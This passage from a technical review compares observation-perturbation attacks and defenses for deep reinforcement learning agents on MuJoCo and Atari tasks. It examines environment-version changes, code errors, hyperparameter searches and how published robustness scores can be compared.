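| MAD | Yes | No | No |
| RS | Yes | No | Yes |
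| SA-RL | No | No | Yes |
| PA-AD | Yes | No | Yes |

SA-RL can attack an agent without access to its internals, but it needs many episodes of training against that agent. An attacker who steals the weights of a deployed robot may know the policy but have no environment to train in. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) considers an attacker who knows the policy but has neither the training environment nor the value function. The paper proves that, for an optimal policy, changing the agent's action distribution as much as possible is equivalent to choosing the perturbation with the lowest expected value. Trained agents are rarely optimal, so the two attacks can differ in practice. Against undefended PPO on Hopper, for example, MAD, which maximizes the change in actions, left the agent with twice as much return as RS, which minimizes estimated value.

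An attacker who sees only the agent's outputs can estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time and measuring how the action probabilities change. This takes 12 queries per step for Hopper's eleven readings, but 28,225 for a stack of four 84×84 frames. An attacker who cannot query the agent can train a substitute on the same task, compute perturbations for it and apply them to the real agent. How well this works depends on how similar the two agents are, so the threat model should include the substitute's training algorithm and data.

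### Sampled and most likely actions

At test time, a stochastic policy can either sample an action from its probabilities or always take the most likely one, which for a Gaussian policy is the mean. Zhang, Duan and colleagues let their robots sample, whereas Sun and colleagues tested their S-PPO agents without sampling.

The same perturbation can affect an agent that always takes its most likely action very differently from one that samples its actions. Suppose there are two actions, and an attack lowers the probability of the right one from 51 to 49 percent. The agent that takes the most likely action now always chooses wrongly, while the sampling agent makes only slightly more mistakes. If the attack instead lowers the probability from 90 to 60 percent, the first agent is unaffected, but the sampling agent's error rate rises from 10 to 40 percent.

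This choice may also affect comparisons between algorithms. Lin and colleagues found that DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of their games and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. But A3C agents can sample their actions, which DQN agents do not do. If the A3C agents sampled theirs here, which the paper does not specify, that could explain part of the difference.

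## Environment versions, training set-ups and inherited code

The MuJoCo tasks and the code researchers use to train agents on them have changed since the first robustness papers. Hopper-v2 and Hopper-v5 are almost the same task, but Ant-v4 gives the agent about a quarter as many sensor readings as Ant-v2 or Ant-v5. Researchers also differ in the networks they train, how they tune them, and which of several trained agents they report.

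### MuJoCo versions 2 to 5

Most researchers run these tasks through Gymnasium, a library maintained by the Farama Foundation. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, v2 and v3 date from 2018 and use mujoco-py, an older interface to the simulator, while v4 and v5 use the newer mujoco package. Version 5 came out in October 2024, and v2 and v3 moved to a separate package in June 2025 because nobody maintained mujoco-py any longer, according to the foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*. The 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang and colleagues predate v4.

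These are the default settings that matter most for robustness tests:

| Setting | v2 and v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: number of readings | 111 | 27 | 105 |
| Ant: penalty for contact forces | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humanoid: number of readings | 376 | 376 | 348 |
| Humanoid: penalty for contact forces | Yes | Always 0, because of a bug | Yes |
| Walker2d: friction of the right foot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
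| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid: upright reward on the step when the robot falls | Yes | Yes | No |

According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation, training results from v2 and v3 are identical under the same settings, and they are comparable with v4 results except on Ant and Humanoid. Results should generally differ between v4 and v5, but the documentation lists HalfCheetah as unchanged, so HalfCheetah is the safest of the common tasks for comparing an old score with a new one.

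Walker2d is a worse choice because the walker's body changed in v5. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, v5 raised the right foot's friction to 1.9 to match the left foot's. The right foot now slides less easily, which could make the gait of an agent trained on v5 easier or harder to disrupt.

A version number does not always fully identify an environment. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, the robot model changed in release 0.21 of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, but the task kept the names Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3. Results from before and after that release are therefore not comparable.

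### The reward for staying upright

In Hopper, the robot receives 1 point for each step it stays upright. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the episode ends by default when the torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Versions before v5 also gave the point on the step when the robot fell. Because the fall ends the episode, the v5 correction lowers a given policy's return by at most 1 point per episode, with or without an attack. In Humanoid, where the reward is 5 points per step, the correction lowers the return by at most 5 points.

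The Farama Foundation reports that the correction also speeds up learning, so two agents trained for the same number of steps on v4 and v5 could differ by far more than 1 point.

From v3 onward, users can also set the size of the upright reward, which can change a robustness score considerably. Adding c to the reward at each step raises the nominal return by cT and the attacked return by cT′, where T and T′ are the lengths of the two episodes. Suppose a Hopper agent earns 3,000 points over 1,000 steps, including an upright reward of 1 per step, and an attack makes it stand still for all 1,000 steps. Its return falls to 1,000, a loss of 67 percent. Without the upright reward, the same behavior would give returns of 2,000 and 0, a loss of 100 percent.

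### Contact forces and the attack surface

Ant has 27 basic readings for positions and velocities, plus contact forces and torques, six for each body part. Older versions also included six for the fixed world around the robot, which were always zero. Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation shows that v4 dropped all the contact readings by default and v5 restored those for the robot's body parts.

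At the same ε, additional readings let an ℓ∞ attacker change a roughly linear policy's action more, because the largest possible change is ε times the sum of the policy's absolute slopes. If the slopes are equal in size, 105 readings allow 3.9 times as large a change as 27. The actual factor could be much smaller, since a real agent may rely little on the added contact forces. At ε = 0.15, the ℓ2 distance from the centre of the perturbation cube to its corners increases from 0.78 to 1.54.

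More readings can also make the attack harder to learn. SA-RL must learn a perturbation for each reading, so its network has 111 outputs on Ant-v2 and 27 on Ant-v4. If SA-RL trains poorly on Ant-v2, the agent's return under attack could be higher there than on Ant-v4, even though its worst-case return is lower.

In Ant-v3, Humanoid-v3 and earlier versions, newer releases of mujoco-py can report contact forces as always zero. Users described the problem on GitHub in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* and pointed out that it changes the reward. The Farama Foundation recommends a mujoco-py release below 2.0 for experiments that use contact forces.

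With this fault, 84 of Ant-v2's 111 readings never vary, and an undefended network does not learn to ignore them. If all the first-layer weights were about equal in size, these 84 readings would account for 76 percent of the largest change an attacker could cause in a neuron's input. SA-PPO's penalty counters this weakness, so its advantage over undefended PPO on Ant may depend partly on which mujoco-py release is used.

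The direct effect on Ant's reward is small. The penalty is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, each clipped to the range from −1 to 1. With 78 readings, it is at most 0.039 per step, or 39 points in a full episode, while good Ant agents score more than 5,000.

Even when a paper names Ant-v5, the number of readings its agent received may be unclear. The *Mujoco (gym)* documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, lists 27 readings for both Ant-v4 and Ant-v5. A paper can remove the doubt by reporting the number.

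### Atari settings

Atari experiments on the same game can also differ in how often the agent chooses an action. Researchers commonly have the agent choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between. An attack on every observation then affects one decision every four frames, but each wrong action lasts four frames. At the same reported attack frequency, an agent that decides on every frame gets more chances to recover.

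With sticky actions, the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. If this happens with probability 0.25 at each decision, a wrong action caused by an attack has a 25 percent chance of never taking effect, but if it does take effect, it may last for several steps. The wrong action still runs for one step on average, since 0.75 × 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1. Sticky actions therefore make a single well-timed attack less reliable without reducing the average number of wrong steps.

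An Atari episode can end when the agent loses a life or when the game is over. Some training code uses the first rule to speed up learning. If the evaluation also uses it, scores in RoadRunner and BankHeist cover only one life, but Pong scores do not change because the game has no lives. Gymnasium provides frame skipping and sticky actions as wrappers around an environment, so a paper needs to list the wrappers its experiments used.

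### Errors passed on between codebases

In the Advis paper, Andam and colleagues examined the public code for the main defenses while writing advrl, their library of re-implementations. They found that the WocaR-RL code builds on the ATLA code, which builds on the SA-PPO code. A single file contains several defenses and the attacks used to test them. The original saved agents load only in these codebases, with the old MuJoCo versions, so other researchers can't easily test them under new conditions.

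The most consequential error they report is in SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics), one of two methods that SA-PPO can use to find the worst observation in B(s). SGLD looks for the ŝ that maximizes

R(ŝ) = Σ (μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s))² / σⱼ²,

where μⱼ is the policy's average for action coordinate j and σⱼ its standard deviation. The search starts at ŝ₀ = s and takes K steps of the form

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj[ŝₖ + η∇R(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) ζ], with η = ε/K.

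Here ζ is standard Gaussian noise, β controls the amount of noise, and proj moves the result back into B(s) if it falls outside. The noise is essential because R has its minimum, 0, at the starting point, where the gradient is also 0. Without noise, the search would never move and the penalty would be 0 for any policy.

Andam and colleagues write that the original code scales this noise incorrectly. Their formula for the error multiplies the noise by η/η, which equals 1 and would change nothing. Their explanation, that the noise becomes negligible when ε is small, suggests that the code multiplies it by η instead:

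η √(2η/β) ζ.

The extra factor has the greatest effect early in training, when SA-PPO's ε is still close to 0. With K = 10 and β = 1, for example, η is 0.00075 when ε reaches 0.0075, a tenth of Hopper's budget. The correct noise then has a standard deviation of 0.039, about five times ε, so the first step usually ends at the boundary of the cube. The extra factor reduces the standard deviation to 0.00003, or 0.4 percent of ε. The search barely leaves s, where the gradient is close to 0, so the penalty measures little of the policy's behavior elsewhere in the cube. At the full budget of 0.075, the faulty noise is still only about 1 percent of ε.

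How much this harmed training depends on details outside the formula. If the code moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, as many attack programs do, even a tiny initial shift is enough to start a useful search. The 2020 results also argue against a large loss of robustness. SA-PPO's other solver, convex relaxation, computes a provable bound on R and doesn't use SGLD. The lowest attacked returns for agents trained with each solver were:

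| Task | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 6,074 | 4,690 |

The SGLD agents did better on all three tasks. A corrected solver might have improved them further, or made the penalty stricter and lowered their nominal return. The MAD attack can also use SGLD, and the same error there would make agents look more robust than they are. However, Andam and colleagues describe the error only in training.

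### Differences between published methods and their code

Andam and colleagues also report that RADIAL's code uses a different loss from the one in its paper. Let A be the advantage of the action taken, r the ratio of its new to its old probability, and

g(r) = min(rA, clip(r)A),

where clip keeps r within a narrow range around 1. The published loss is −g(r*), where r* is the lowest ratio an attacker could cause if A is positive and the highest if A is negative. The code instead takes the smallest value of g among the lowest ratio, the highest ratio and the ratio without an attack.

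As printed, however, the two losses are equal if the code uses the same bounds as the published loss, even though the code computes more terms. When A is positive, g never decreases as r grows, so the lowest ratio gives the smallest value. When A is negative, g never increases as r grows, so the highest ratio gives the smallest value.

The weighting of the loss could matter more. RADIAL's code trains on κ times the ordinary PPO loss plus (1 − κ) times the robust loss, while the pseudocode for advrl adds β times the robust loss to the full PPO loss. The two are equivalent, apart from overall scale, when β = (1 − κ)/κ. Andam and colleagues searched values of β only up to 0.1. If their experiments followed the pseudocode, this corresponds to κ of at least 0.91, and the search excluded versions of RADIAL that give the robust loss more weight.

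For WocaR-RL, the paper describes a weight that strengthens the penalty in states where a wrong action would be especially costly:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the policy's expected return from s, and the minimum is the estimated worst-case return over all actions a. Andam and colleagues found that the code omits this weight and estimates the worst-case return with a fixed ε of 0.01 on every task, although the usual test budget on HalfCheetah is 0.15.

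Their own version includes the weight and raises ε gradually to the test budget. It is closer to the published description but is not the program that produced the original results. Its very low return under attack on HalfCheetah therefore doesn't show how the original agents would have done against the same attackers.

The new code may have its own problems. In the appendix, the formula for PA-ATLA's perturbation step maximizes the change in the agent's action without using the attacker's learned target action. The formula in the main text brings the agent's action as close as possible to that target, as expected, so the appendix probably contains a misprint.

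The Advis paper proposes a competing defense and mentions no reply from the original authors or outside confirmation of these findings. The claims about missing or altered code are easy to check in the public repositories, but measuring the effect of each error would require training agents with and without it.

### Network, training length and tuning

The same defense name can refer to different methods. The strongest ATLA agents in the 2021 paper combined alternating training with the SA-PPO penalty and used an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier observations. Andam and colleagues tested ATLA without the penalty and used an MLP with two layers of 64 units, which has no memory. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of alternating training, but it provides little evidence about the full 2021 method, because a network with memory can compare successive observations and may correct for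 some of the attacker's changes.

Training length also affects comparisons. Andam and colleagues trained every agent for 2 million steps, as the 2020 paper did for Hopper and Walker2d. They excluded one defense, ACoE, because it had not converged by then. For ATLA, the 2 million steps did not include those used to train the attackers. This favors ATLA, but including them would have left its agents less time to learn.

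Tuning can favor either the defended or the undefended agent. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used published hyperparameters that suited ordinary PPO and searched only the weight of the SA-PPO penalty. This gave undefended PPO the better-tuned training set-up. Andam and colleagues tuned each defense separately, but with searches of different sizes:

| Defense | Settings in the search |
|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 24, or 72 if the policy and value networks had separate learning rates |
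| RADIAL | 24 or 72, as for SA-PPO |
| WocaR-RL | 36, or 324 with separate learning rates |
| Advis | 135 |

A larger search gives a method more chances of a lucky result. If all settings were equally good and their measured scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 24 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 135 about 2.6. With a standard deviation of 200 points, the larger search would gain roughly 130 points more from luck than the smaller one. Advis also trained on larger batches of data because it used five parallel copies of the environment, while the other defenses used two.

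### Best, median and average agents

Suppose the attacked returns of agents trained with identical settings are normally distributed with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 300. With 15 such agents, reporting the best return instead of the median would raise the expected score from about 1,500 to about 2,020, without any change to the method.

The mean and median can also differ when some training runs fail. If 12 of 15 agents still score 1,500 points under attack and the other three score 200, the median is 1,500 and the mean is 1,240. The median describes a typical agent, but a user who can train only one agent would also want to know about the one-in-five chance of failure.

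For SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues reported the agent with the median attacked return among 11 runs. For SA-PPO, they reported individual agents in the main table and showed the spread of at least 15 more agents in box plots. The interquartile mean that Andam and colleagues use can hide a failed run. If they pool the episodes of their three agents and one agent always collapses, a third of the episodes are failures. Discarding the lowest quarter removes most of these, so failures make up only a sixth of the episodes averaged.

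### Systematic differences and noise

Training more agents reduces noise but does not remove systematic differences, such as those between Ant-v4 and Ant-v5. If the standard deviation between agents is 300 points, the average score has a standard error of 173 points with three agents and 65 with 21.

| Difference between two papers | Effect on comparing their scores |
|---|---|
| Random seeds | Noise |
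| Small changes in the order of the simulator's calculations | Mostly noise; individual episodes differ, but averages should stay close |
| Upright reward on the final step | Negligible directly, possibly larger through training |
| HalfCheetah-v4 and HalfCheetah-v5 | Comparable |
| Walker2d before v5 and Walker2d-v5 | Not comparable, because the physics differs |
| Ant or Humanoid with different readings | Not comparable, because the agent and attacker have different inputs |
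| Best agent and median agent | Not comparable without the full set of results |
| MLP and LSTM, or different loss functions | Comparable as complete systems, but not as tests of a single defense |

A comparison within one paper avoids the version problem if all its agents use the same environment. The ranking may still change in another version, especially on Ant, where defenses can handle the contact readings differently.

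For Walker2d, researchers could directly measure part of the effect of changing versions. The observation has 17 coordinates in both v2 and v5, so a network trained on v2 can run on v5 without modification. Testing the same agent with the right foot's friction at 0.9 and then at 1.9 would show how much the change in physics affects its nominal and attacked returns. Researchers would need the network's weights and normalization statistics in a form that new code can load.

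## The same defenses scored in different papers

The conventional perturbation budgets have stayed the same since 2020, while attackers, simulator versions and training code have changed. Comparing one defense's scores at the same ε across papers therefore shows how much these other choices matter.

Each cell in the table below gives the nominal return and then the lowest return under any attack in that test. The 2020 scores come from the SA-MDP paper and the 2021 scores from the ATLA paper, both by Zhang and colleagues. For 2026, Andam and colleagues tested each defense alone in the Advis paper. In the RaC paper, they added the SA-PPO penalty to RADIAL and WocaR-RL and used the same attackers.

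| Defense | Year | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, SGLD solver | 2020 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | Not tested |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 2020 | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | Not tested |
| SA-PPO | 2021 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| SA-PPO | 2026 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 | 4,903 → 3,796 |
| ATLA, LSTM with penalty | 2021 | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 6,157 → 4,806 |
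| ATLA, LSTM | 2021 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| ATLA, MLP | 2021 | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| ATLA, MLP | 2026 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 | 5,401 → 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 2026 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 | 4,294 → 1,934 |
| RADIAL | 2026 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 | 4,054 → 4,028 |
| RADIAL with penalty | 2026 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 | 5,272 → 4,614 |
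| WocaR-RL | 2026 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 | 5,666 → −89 |
| WocaR-RL with penalty | 2026 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 | 4,786 → 4,397 |

SA-PPO's score changed little on Hopper, fell by more than 80 percent on Walker2d, and rose on HalfCheetah. Stronger attackers can only lower a given agent's score, so they cannot explain the rise. RADIAL's HalfCheetah score did not fall either. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 4,009 under MAD in 2021, and a retrained agent scored 4,028 under the much larger attack suite of 2026.

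### SA-PPO in 2020 and 2021

The SA-PPO agents in the 2021 tests may be the same convex-relaxation agents from 2020. On Hopper, the nominal returns are 3,704.1 ± 2.2 in 2020 and 3,705 ± 2 in 2021. On Walker2d, they are 4,486.6 ± 60.7 and 4,487 ± 61. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce such similar returns on both tasks. If the agents are the same, retraining and network size cannot explain any difference in their attacked returns.

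On Hopper, the 2021 minimum of 1,076 has a standard error of about 112 points, so it is not clearly lower than the 2020 figure of 1,224.

On Walker2d, the lowest return under attack rose from 2,076 in 2020 to 2,908 in 2021, although the 2021 test included the new SA-RL attack. Under the RS attack alone, the return was 2,168 in 2020 and 3,808 in 2021, when Zhang and colleagues tried 30 settings for the attack. If both tests used the same agent, its worst-case return is at most about 2,076, and the 2021 figure of 2,908 is about 800 points too high.

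Even random noise, which needs no tuning, gave different results. On Hopper, SA-PPO's return under noise was 3,709 ± 24 in the 2020 paper and 2,710 ± 801 in the 2021 paper. On Walker2d, it rose from 4,475 to 4,867, which is 380 points above the agent's nominal return in the 2021 paper. Either the test procedure changed or the 2021 paper's attacked and nominal returns came from different agents, and the published scores are consistent with both explanations.

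### SA-PPO's fall on Walker2d

The 2020 and 2026 agents both trained for 2 million steps, so training length does not explain the drop from 2,076 or 2,468 to 401. New types of attack explain only a small part of it. In 2026, the RS attack alone lowered SA-PPO's return to 803, and SA-RL lowered it by a further 402 points.

The RaC paper helps narrow down the other causes. Its RaC-SA method uses the SA-PPO penalty but adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The RaC-SA agent had the same 64×64 network, training length and budget as the SA-PPO agent and faced the same set of attacker configurations. Its lowest return on Walker2d was 3,866. The new simulator version, the network and the larger attacker search may each have lowered SA-PPO's score, but even together they do not make a score as low as 401 inevitable for an agent trained with this penalty.

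The weight of the penalty is a more likely cause. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried values of κ from 0.003 to 1, while in 2026 Andam and colleagues stopped at 0.1. If Walker2d needs a value above 0.1, Andam and colleagues could not have found it. However, the two scales match only if both programs average the penalty in the same way. RaC-SA also rescales the gradient of the penalty and uses the full ε from the start of training, so its advantage may not come from the adjustable weight alone.

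Agent selection may also have contributed. Andam and colleagues first discarded agents with poor nominal returns, and their SA-PPO agent earned 6,129 points without an attack, about 1,200 more than the better of the 2020 agents. Across both 2026 papers, the three Walker2d agents with nominal returns above 6,000 also have the three lowest attacked returns. Fast walking may leave less room for error. RADIAL is a counterexample, with low returns both without an attack (3,114) and under attack (543).

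Part of the gap comes from the summary statistic. The score of 401 is an average over the middle half of the episodes, and the standard deviation over all episodes is 2,097. If the returns cluster around 400 and 6,000, that standard deviation would put about 17 percent of the episodes in the upper group. The middle half excludes those episodes, but a plain mean, as in the 2020 paper, would include them and be about 1,350 under the same attacker.

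The effect of Walker2d-v5 itself is unknown because these papers do not test the same agent on both the old and new versions. Chance differences between training runs are also hard to rule out with three agents per method.

### What changed between the two ATLA scores

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also tested ATLA without the SA-PPO penalty, and then without the LSTM as well. The 2026 test left out both, so the 2021 results account for part of the difference:

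| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty, 2021 | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 |
| Change without the penalty | −548 | −20 | −2,321 |
| Further change with an MLP in place of the LSTM | −248 | −1,006 | −315 |
| All other differences between the tests | −107 | −1,991 | −1,827 |
| ATLA with MLP, 2026 | 869 | 222 | 343 |

The penalty and the LSTM account for almost 90 percent of the gap on Hopper, 59 percent on HalfCheetah and 34 percent on Walker2d. These shares are rough because each score comes from a separately trained agent and the penalty might have a larger or smaller effect with an MLP.

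HalfCheetah shows the remaining difference most clearly because its task is the same in the old and new versions and the two MLP agents have almost equal nominal returns, 5,417 and 5,401. The drop from 2,170 to 343 must therefore come from the attacker search, the training of the agent or the summary statistic. Separating these would require running the 2026 attackers on the 2021 agent.

The training code differs too. Andam and colleagues raised ε gradually while training the ATLA agent, which the original code did not do. They did this to help training converge, but it also gave the agent less practice against full-strength attacks.

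### RADIAL and WocaR-RL without the penalty

WocaR-RL's score of −89 on HalfCheetah appears to describe only one component of the method, so it may not mean that the full method failed. The published training loss combines the worst-case estimate with a weighted SA-PPO penalty, but Andam and colleagues left that penalty out of defenses other than SA-PPO to isolate each method's contribution. Their search for WocaR-RL also lists only one robustness weight, although the full loss needs two.

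When Andam and colleagues added the penalty, WocaR-RL's lowest return rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah, from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d and from 596 to 1,151 on Hopper. RADIAL gained 586, 3,434 and 195 points on the same tasks. Because the simulator version, network, training length and attacker configurations were the same with and without the penalty, these results isolate its effect better than any comparison with an older paper, though the agents with the penalty were newly trained and separately tuned.

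An independent result supports this reading. Chen and colleagues tested WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15, and their strongest attack reduced its discounted return by at most 12 percent. They used far fewer attackers, and discounting gives most weight to the first few hundred steps, but an agent that ran backward from the start, as the 2026 agent's negative score suggests it did, would still have lost nearly all of its discounted return.

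The RaC paper also offers a theoretical reason for combining the losses. Let J(π) be the discounted return without an attack and J(π_wc) the return under the strongest attacker. Andam and colleagues prove that

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + α E[D(π, π_wc)].

A is the advantage of the actions taken under attack, and D is the total variation distance between the action distributions with and without the attack. RADIAL's loss reduces the first term and the SA-PPO penalty reduces the second. A similar bound holds for WocaR-RL. At γ = 0.99, α is 19,800 times the largest advantage, so the bound gives a reason to combine the two methods but is no use for predicting the combination's score. The same paper corrects the constant in the 2020 theorem described at the start, from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward.

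Leaving out the penalty also affects the ranking of Advis, the defense proposed by Andam and colleagues. Among the six methods in their paper, Advis has the highest worst score on every task: 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. But with the penalty, RADIAL and WocaR-RL both beat it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, by as much as 2,289 points, and Advis leads them only on Hopper. Andam and colleagues also trained Advis without the penalty, so adding it might improve Advis too.

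### The attacker sweep

For each agent, Andam and colleagues trained attackers at every combination of a fixed list of hyperparameter values, a procedure known as grid search. They trained three attackers per combination, each with a different random seed. Andam and colleagues give the computing time for each type of attack:

| Attack | Values in the grid | Configurations | Attackers | Processor-hours per agent and task |
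|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 6 learning rates, 6 robustness weights, 4 update speeds | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 5 learning rates each for actor and critic, 2 values for each of 3 other settings | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 6 learning rates each for actor and critic, 2 activations, 3 entropy weights, 2 clip ranges | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |

Every SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million steps, as long as the agent did. These two attacks alone thus took about 3.8 billion training steps for one agent on one task. The whole sweep took about 8,292 processor-hours per task for the six methods in the Advis paper, excluding the training of the agents and the extra attacks used to select them.

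Andam and colleagues claim that their sweep covers 6 to 14 times as many configurations as earlier tests, which used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. These factors seem to be 1,296/216 and 432/30, which count three runs of one configuration as three configurations. Counting each configuration once would reduce the factors to 2 and about 5. The repeated runs are still useful because a second run may find a stronger attack.

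In the Advis paper, PA-AD used 68 percent of the computing time but found the lowest return in only one of the 18 combinations of method and task, where it beat RS by 8 points. RS found the lowest return in ten combinations with 12 percent of the computing time. PA-AD is still needed, because in the RaC paper it lowered one agent's return on Walker2d to 1,603, while neither RS nor SA-RL got below 2,667.

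### Overlap between the strongest configurations

For each pair of defenses, Andam and colleagues measured the overlap between the strongest 5 percent of PA-AD configurations with the Jaccard similarity

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of configurations in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Five percent of 432 is about 22. If two such sets have 11 configurations in common, the similarity is 11/33, or 0.33. Two sets drawn at random would share about one configuration, for a similarity of about 0.03. As noted at the start, the overlap was low, and the authors conclude that researchers need to tune the attack separately for each defense.

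This advice is sensible, but low overlap is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If 100 configurations do almost equal damage to an agent, which 22 rank highest is a matter of chance. The top 22 from two runs of the same sweep against the same agent might then overlap just as little, even though any of the 100 would work well. One could check this with the three random seeds per configuration. A more direct test would be to train an attacker against one defense using the configuration that works best against another, and measure how much weaker the attack becomes.

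### Grid search and random search

Random search draws hyperparameters from a continuous range and may find strong attacks with fewer attempts. Andam and colleagues tried it for RS attacks on PA-ATLA agents, with 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid search did, but the larger searches came closer.

A short calculation suggests why. If 5 percent of the range gives strong attacks, n random draws include at least one with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

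| Configurations drawn | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one from the strongest 5 percent | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% |

A random search with 56 draws, 39 percent of the RS configurations in the grid, will usually find a strong attack but may well miss the strongest. Andam and colleagues prefer the grid because it adds no randomness to the evaluation. Publishing the random draws would also let others repeat the search, although a lucky draw could still favor one defense. The experiment covers only one attack and one defense, so random search might do better or worse with PA-AD, which accounts for most of the computation.

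### How attacker tuning can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, agent A's worst-case return is 1,500 and agent B's is 1,200. One in ten attacker configurations reduces A to its worst case, and one in fifty does the same to B. Each agent's return is 2,000 under all other configurations.

If researchers try 30 random configurations on each agent, they find A's weakness 96 percent of the time and B's 45 percent of the time. In about half of such tests, A scores 1,500 and B scores 2,000, so the less robust agent comes first. With 432 configurations per agent, this almost never happens. Unequal searches cause the same error. If the paper that introduces B runs 432 configurations against A and only 30 against B, it will rank B first 55 percent of the time.

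The 2026 scores on Walker2d contain a real reversal between types of attack:

| Lowest return on Walker2d | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

PA-ATLA would lead by more than 2,500 points if SA-RL were the only attack used, while Advis would lead by nearly 1,600 if only RS were used. Even against 600 SA-RL attackers, PA-ATLA's return was almost three times its return against RS, so a large search within one type of attack can miss a serious weakness.

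### Conditions for a valid comparison

To compare attacks across two papers, the attacks must be run on the same saved agents, including their normalization statistics, in the same environment and with the same perturbation set. Differences in return then come from the attacks and the sampling of episodes. The SA-PPO scores of 2020 and 2021 may come from the same saved agents, but their results under random noise differ.

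A comparison of defenses needs the same task version, physical perturbation size, network, training length and summary statistic, along with several training runs and comparable tuning effort for each method. New attackers should be trained against each agent, with the same search space and number of attempts. Each defense must also be trained with the loss function its name implies, which matters most where the SA-PPO penalty is optional.

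The underlying training algorithm must also match. In a further test, Andam and colleagues trained agents with A3C instead of PPO and attacked them with RS. On Walker2d, RADIAL scored 1,726 and the SA-PPO penalty scored 714. With PPO under the same attack, the penalty had scored higher, at 803 to RADIAL's 543.

The Advis and RaC papers come closest to meeting these conditions. They use the same budgets, network, training length, attacker grid and summary statistic, and they report the same scores for the three defenses they share. But Andam and colleagues eliminated weak candidates with 20 learned attackers of mixed types in the Advis paper and with 40 RS attackers in the RaC paper. Advis also trained on larger batches of data than the older defenses. These differences are small compared with the 2,289-point gap on Walker2d between Advis and WocaR-RL with the penalty, but they could matter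 for the 82-point gap on Hopper between Advis and RaC-Radial, the best RaC method there.

Both papers come from the same three authors and use the same code, so their agreement is not an independent replication. No comparison here between different research groups meets the conditions. The closest is ATLA with an MLP on HalfCheetah, where the task and network type match but the trained agents, attacker search and summary statistic differ.

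## Evaluation suites and libraries

Since 2024, several research groups have released software that aims to standardize robustness tests. They follow the example of image classification, where *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) credits shared benchmarks such as RobustBench with making results reproducible and comparable. RobustBench keeps a public leaderboard of trained classifiers. In its best-known ranking, every classifier receives the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The standard attack is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs with the same settings on every model.

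This recipe is hard to copy in reinforcement learning. Unlike a classifier's answers, which don't affect the next test image, an agent's actions determine which states it encounters, so two agents rarely face the same data. An attack must also lower the total reward over perhaps 1,000 steps rather than cause a single wrong label, and a changed action may do no harm or cause a fall 50 steps later. The strongest attackers therefore train against the agent itself, which requires a new search for good settings for each agent. Budgets are also harder to compare, because the physical size of a normalized budget depends on the agent, while classifier budgets share a unit, the pixel step.

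### Changed physics in RRLS

Tests of changed physics also varied widely before the suites appeared. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists Hopper and HalfCheetah tests that draw mass, friction and joint damping from Gaussian distributions, a spacecraft-landing test with delayed actions, and a highway-merging test that varies where the other cars start.

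Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite to standardize such tests. It covers six MuJoCo tasks. The agent sees the true state, and the simulator changes one, two or three physical parameters within default ranges. These are some of the ranges in the three-parameter sets:

| Task | Parameter | Normal value | Tested range |
|---|---|---|---|
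| Ant | Torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Ant | Mass of the front left leg | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 |
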